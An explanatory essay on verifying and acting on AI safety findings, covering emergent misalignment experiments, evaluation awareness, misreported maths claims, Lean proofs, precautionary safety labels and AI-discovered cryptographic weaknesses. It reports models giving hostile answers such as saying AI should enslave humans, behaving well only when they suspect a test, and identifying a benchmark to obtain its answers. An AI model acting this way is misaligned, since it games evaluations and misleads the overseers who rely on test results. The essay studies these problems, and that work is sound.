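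The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model first, using unreleased questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions. OpenMined's software handled the requests and approvals.

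"Double-blind" means something different here than in medical trials. It also differs from blind analysis in physics, because the evaluator can know which answers would be surprising. The method protects only against the developer seeing the test in advance. It can't correct a bad answer key, and secrecy may let a bad key go uncorrected for longer. OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because those tasks were public.

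### Control models and emergent misalignment

Researchers also get surprising results about how models behave, and these are harder to check because there is often no known correct answer to compare them with. In February 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues reported one such result in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code contained an unmentioned security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Asked for its thoughts about humans, for instance, it might say that AI should enslave them. On eight selected questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

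There were several less interesting explanations. Extra training on code might damage a model whatever the code is like. Flawed code might have this effect regardless of why somebody wanted it. Or the training might just have removed the model's reluctance to help with harmful requests, as many other methods do. Betley and colleagues trained a separate control model to test each of these:

| What the model trained on | Hostile answers to unrelated questions | What this argues against |
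|---|---|---|
| Code with undisclosed flaws | About 20% | |
| Similar requests, answered with secure code | Almost none | Any training on code is enough |
| Flawed code that the user wanted for a security class | Almost none | Flawed code is enough by itself |
| Replies that comply with harmful requests | Far fewer | The model had only lost its reluctance to help |

The security-class control is the most informative. It used the same flawed code as the main experiment and changed only the user's request, so that supplying the code was no longer deceptive. The hostile answers almost disappeared, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered. The controls can't show what changed inside the model.

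The 20% figure needs some care because the team chose the eight questions partly for the interesting answers they produced. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the model misbehaved about 6% of the time. That rate is still far from zero, and it is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves on questions that weren't picked for their answers.

People who hear a result tend to feel that they could have predicted it, so Betley and colleagues also checked how surprising their results were before publishing them. They gave other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the project, reported that these researchers found the real results highly surprising. The method resembles Luis Alvarez's program, which hid a physicist's real histogram among fakes. In Bayesian terms, the survey roughly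 measured the prior probability of the results before hindsight could alter it. Controls and replication were still needed to show that the effect was real.

Other groups soon found the effect too. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on data such as bad medical advice and got hostile or harmful answers up to 40% of the time, even from models much smaller than GPT-4o. This made it unlikely that the effect was peculiar to GPT-4o or to code.

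### When the model suspects a test

Control models can't remove the doubt that comes from evaluation awareness. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

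Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and the model never does anything harmful. If its suspicions make no difference, they can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the 40 tests in which it had no suspicion are informative. The limit then becomes

$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7\%$$

which is more than twenty times weaker. Running more tests of the same kind helps slowly, since only one in 25 counts. And the 40 may not be typical. They might be unusually simple tests, for example, in which the model had little opportunity to misbehave.

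The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it was suspicious. A model can mention the possibility of a test and then do what it would have done anyway. It might also be suspicious during ordinary work, in which case the tests would be more representative than they seem. Evaluators need to know whether suspicion is more common in tests than in real use, and whether it changes what the model does. Transcripts can also understate suspicion, because a model may suspect a test without writing so.

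Comparing the transcripts that mention a test with those that don't is a quick first check, but it can't isolate the effect of recognising the test. An obviously artificial story may make a model more likely to recognise a test and, separately, less likely to misbehave. Researchers get better evidence by keeping the task the same and changing the model's recognition of the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity patterns associated with being tested, then rerunning behavioural tests. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But suppressing any internal pattern could disturb a model, so researchers also need a control in which they suppress an unrelated one.

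A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect tests of ability, where it tends to raise the score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes two of the 11 flagged BrowseComp problems. In both, the model guessed that its question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and obtained the answer. Evaluators could see this in the transcripts and run the problems again. They have no such easy remedy when a model behaves well because it thinks somebody is watching, since its transcript may look the same as that of a model that always behaves well.

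### What a proof checker settles

People can misreport a valid proof, even though mathematics seems much easier to check because a proof is either valid or not. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand of these problems.

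The claim lasted only a few days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025) reports an objection from Thomas Bloom, a mathematician whose website catalogues the problems. Listing a problem as open on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

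Finding these forgotten papers was useful, and an accurate announcement would have been uncontroversial. The claim should have been checked by asking Bloom or reading how the website defined "open". Checking the mathematics more carefully would not have helped, since the published solutions could have been correct.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof had also been written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI published the ordinary and Lean versions on 26 October, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

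In Lean, the author has to state the theorem and every definition precisely, then justify each step using the rules of logic and results that Lean has already checked. A small central program verifies every step and rejects any that has a gap, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof and however convincing it sounds. Lean can also list any unproved assumptions the proof relies on, and anyone can repeat the check on their own computer.

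The chance that a false theorem passes Lean's check is so small that the prior probability hardly matters. A mathematician who thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would prove the conjecture in 2026 should still accept the Lean proof. Few experiments can be checked this reliably, because the experimenter could always have overlooked a loose cable or a contaminated tube.

However, people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Some of Lean's conventions can surprise a newcomer. Subtracting natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. This means *a* − *b* = 0 does not imply *a* = *b*, as it ordinarily would. A theorem can also become trivial by accident if its conditions contradict each other, because no case satisfies them and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

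In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, produced a valid Lean proof for Erdős problem 124. Mathematicians noticed that the version it had proved was much easier than the one in an earlier paper because the conditions differed. Lean could check the proof, but not whether it addressed the version Erdős and his colleagues cared about.

Specialists can compare the formal statement of the local smoothing conjecture and its definitions with the ones they have used for decades. This takes some expertise but is far less work than checking the whole proof. They can also test whether the formal statement implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, as the true conjecture does. A statement weakened by mistake probably would not imply them.

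People also have to find out whether a result is new, which Lean doesn't check either. There was little doubt that this one was. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture and its relatives for decades, and had settled even the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture only in 2025, so they would very likely have noticed an earlier proof of the full conjecture. For an obscure Erdős problem that few people have worked on, someone still has to search the literature and ask experts.

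## When should AI developers act on an unconfirmed finding?

Developers cannot safely run an experiment that would settle whether an AI model would help somebody make a biological weapon, so they have to use substitutes such as exams and planning exercises. The results are often unclear, but developers still have to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

### Classifying a model as a precaution

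Some AI companies define levels of risk in advance and attach a set of safeguards to each. *Precautionary classification* means applying the safeguards of a higher level because tests cannot rule that level out. This reverses the burden of proof that physicists face when they claim an effect is real, because the developer has to show that a danger is absent before it relaxes its safeguards.

Anthropic (2023) set out such levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised many times since. The company distinguishes two kinds of test. A model that does badly on the easier *rule-out* tests probably lacks the dangerous ability, and a model that consistently passes the harder *rule-in* tests probably has it. Rule-in tests usually need trials with people, so they are slow and expensive, and a model can be ready for release while its status is still undecided. A poor result on a rule-out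 test is also reliable only if the model was doing its best, which evaluation awareness puts in some doubt.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had never used before, and called this a "precautionary, provisional action". Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same month, stayed at ASL-2. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

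Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each with a stated uncertainty of 13 points. Anthropic had decided the risk would be acceptable if Claude multiplied the score by 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if by 5 or more.

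Opus 4 multiplied the score by 2.53, which is below the acceptable limit. But if the control group's true average was 20% rather than 25%, well within the stated uncertainty, the figure would be

$$\frac{63}{20} = 3.15$$

and if it was 12%, the figure would be above 5. The trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one. It was also a weak substitute for the real task, since writing a plan requires no laboratory skill, and every participant's plan had critical failures.

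The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, compared with control group | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First virology task, five attempts | Rules out below 50%, rules in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task, five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered at least as well as experts | Concern above 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |

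Opus 4 passed the upper limit on one virology task, but it did slightly worse on the weapons questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 18. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models over three days, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but it still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Sonnet 4 fell between the limits on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for it, so the decision did not rest on the limits alone. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided after weighing all the evidence, including a separate internal team's critique of the test results. They concluded that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. They could not rule out that it had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but they did not conclude that it had.

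Anthropic made part of the decision before the tests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were needed and to start finding their faults. This was sensible, but it makes the label weaker evidence about Opus 4 than it appears, because the model might have received the same label with somewhat lower scores.

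Because of the label, Anthropic began using other AI models to monitor conversations with Opus 4 and block a narrow range of help with weapons, at first only biological ones. It offered rewards to people who found ways around the blocks. To protect the model's weights from theft, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. These measures were aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company still considered itself vulnerable to attacks by governments.

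If Opus 4 was harmless, the safeguards used some extra computing and blocked some legitimate users' questions unnecessarily, although Anthropic let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. The safeguards might have helped prevent a catastrophe if the model was dangerous. Under the decision rule for unconfirmed results, developers are justified in acting even when the probability of danger is low, because a false alarm would do so little harm.

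Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It does not seem to have published a conclusion, and the policy's public history, which runs to May 2026, records none. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* addendum, for a slightly updated Opus, lists tests for ruling out ASL-4 alongside "additional" tests for ASL-3, and the human trial in a later Anthropic system card was for ASL-4. As the models improved, Anthropic apparently turned to the next threshold, and whether Opus 4 had crossed the previous one stopped mattering much.

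### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI chose to treat the system as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system met the definition. That definition is close to Anthropic's, since it requires that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

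The label again triggered safeguards, including refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), saying that although the company could not be sure of the danger, releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

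Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of Anthropic's biology tests. By contrast, *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent review of OpenAI's evaluations, found that the new system performed about as well as earlier models such as o3. If so, the label may reflect a change in OpenAI's caution, or in what the system could do with its new tools, more than greater biological knowledge.

### A threshold met by a forecast

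Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as another precaution, even though it had not found that the threshold required one. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

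In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

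Five days earlier, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

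Both documents involve a doubling, but METR used a later baseline and looked at well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers AI capabilities in general. METR's estimate therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. But it is evidence that a large acceleration had already happened, and someone who read only the filing could easily think it was still to come. Outsiders can't do much to resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

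A classification based on a forecast is also harder to test than one based on an unclear result. More trials could in principle have shown whether Opus 4 was below its threshold. But if the expected progress doesn't arrive next year, Anthropic could say that it will come the year after. A forecast with a date and a probability would let people check whether the company was right.

### Criticisms of precautionary labels

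A provisional label can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives that model's reasoning version a High label, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and again says there is no definitive evidence. Newer models are usually more capable, so a developer that couldn't rule out the danger last time has little reason to drop the safeguards now. But it should still try to resolve the uncertainty, because until then some biologists' legitimate questions will be blocked and policymakers won't know whether the danger they are planning for exists.

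The label can also make it unclear what the company found. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, because Anthropic's policy requires them in both cases. But anyone trying to understand the risk needs to know whether the danger was demonstrated or the test was inconclusive. News reports can omit this uncertainty. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) says in its first sentence that the model "might" raise the risk, but its headline leaves out the word.

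Some people suspect that AI companies issue warnings for publicity, since a model that might help make weapons sounds impressive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports a widespread belief that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. Anthropic's November statement invites this suspicion because it appeared in a document for investors, many of whom would welcome faster progress. But companies are also supposed to disclose risks in securities filings, and the timing alone doesn't show a motive.

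Anthropic, with Opus 4, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT agent, can reply that they accepted real costs and blocked some customers' requests. Biosecurity specialists also supported OpenAI's decision. *Risky Business*, a report from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls that decision a model for other developers. Anthropic's reply is stronger because it did two things that a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do. It published results that made Opus 4 look less dangerous, including the model's score on the weapons questions, and it kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level.

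Outsiders still have to trust much of this. The review *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI's standard for protecting a High model as so vague that no outsider could show the company had failed to meet it.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

A developer can put safeguards on its own model without telling the public much about the danger. Acting on a finding that affects everyone's computers is harder, because other people have to do most of the work and describing the problem may help attackers.

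In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, but haven't said exactly when. Rumours of a different, more alarming result began to spread before any official announcement.

The rumours concerned RSA, a widely used encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog comment, later struck out, that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to find such primes but didn't know how much to believe them. Four days later an app developer posted a rumour that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048, the version common in banking, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard this from a few people.

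Small clues then seemed to confirm the story. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that an Anthropic engineer drew attention to a new group for reviewing code-breaking discoveries. Hours later, a cryptography workshop organiser renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim about RSA.

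On 30 November Anthropic published research on another subject, a theoretical attack on two *post-quantum* standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The publication seemed to end the scare. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes an IBM researcher who calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needs.

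Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting cryptographic systems now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said the advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

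Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the first public confirmation from outside the United States. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters on 3 December that there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Whitehouse gave no specifics, so the public could not check the claim. His statement is still useful evidence because the NCSC employs experts who can judge such a claim and has no product to sell.

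OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December. The version OpenAI published says that the weaknesses have always existed, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers. It does not name the algorithms or say how much computing an attack would take or whether it would need a quantum computer. It also leaves unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, the second discovery was close to an independent replication. If they found different ones, each finding has less support but the problem is wider.

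### Confusion, markets and the case for secrecy

In the three days between the NSA's warning and the joint statement, even specialist publications linked the warning to the wrong research. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gave Anthropic's published attack as an example of the advances the NSA had cited. A US official had said the warning was about a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The mistake mattered because Anthropic's papers concerned the standards that the NSA wanted people to adopt.

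Investors also had to guess whether Bitcoin was affected. It relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, and the NSA had neither said that this method was affected nor ruled it out. The Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell from above $59,000 on Wednesday afternoon, 2 December, to $48,260 on Friday, a drop of about 18%. By Thursday afternoon, digital currencies had lost roughly $170 billion within 24 hours, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*.

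Selling may have been rational, because a thief who broke bitcoin's cryptography could take other people's coins, and no central authority could reverse the transactions. But sellers were reacting to the possibility that the weakness affects bitcoin, which the announcement had left open, and the fall in price is not evidence that it does.

Ciaran Martin, formerly of the NCSC, called the AI companies' silence during the rumours "a clown show". If the claim about RSA was false, the companies could perhaps have denied it, but denials can give information away. A company that says RSA is safe and then refuses to comment on elliptic curves has told attackers where to look. Saying nothing about any algorithm avoids this but lets false rumours continue.

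There was also a case for speaking sooner. Attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it years later, so each month of delay in replacing weak encryption may expose more secrets. In early December, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing and could not share the details, but that replacing weak encryption was urgent. The public was therefore being asked to trust people who knew more than it did.

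Officials and companies may also have disagreed about further research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography. In a joint statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they restricted access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

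### Could the public tell what was known and what to do?

| Case | What was established | What stayed unknown | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Test scores, some near or above Anthropic's limits | Whether it could really help a novice make a weapon | Very little, because Anthropic applied the safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI could not exclude the danger | The same | Very little, for the same reason |
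| AI research threshold | Anthropic expected a large acceleration, and METR estimated one | Whether the threshold had already been crossed | Unclear |
| Cryptography | A real weakness in methods now in use | Which methods, and how hard an attack would be | Move to post-quantum methods, and keep devices updated |

Of these cases, Anthropic handled Opus 4 best. Readers could see the scores and understand why the company had made its decision, even if they disagreed with it. The main gap was that Anthropic set no date by which it would settle the question or explain why it couldn't. The research threshold is the least satisfactory case, because readers of the filing and METR's estimate are still unsure what has already happened, and people outside the company can't learn from either what to do differently.

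The cryptography announcement shows that advice can be useful without the details. Post-quantum methods protect against the withheld weaknesses whichever older algorithms are affected, and quantum computers already gave people good reason to adopt them. The advice was much less clear about timing. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving their own systems by the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its targets of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Whitehouse said that these targets were sufficient to manage the risk, and that organisations able to move faster should do so.

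Large organisations with old equipment can't move as fast as an AI company, so both timetables may be reasonable. But a hospital or a bank that has to choose between them needs to know how hard the attack is, and only the people who have seen the finding can judge that. The joint statement gives no date for publishing the details. The companies could at least say what must happen before publication, for example that critical systems have moved, and who will decide when it has happened.
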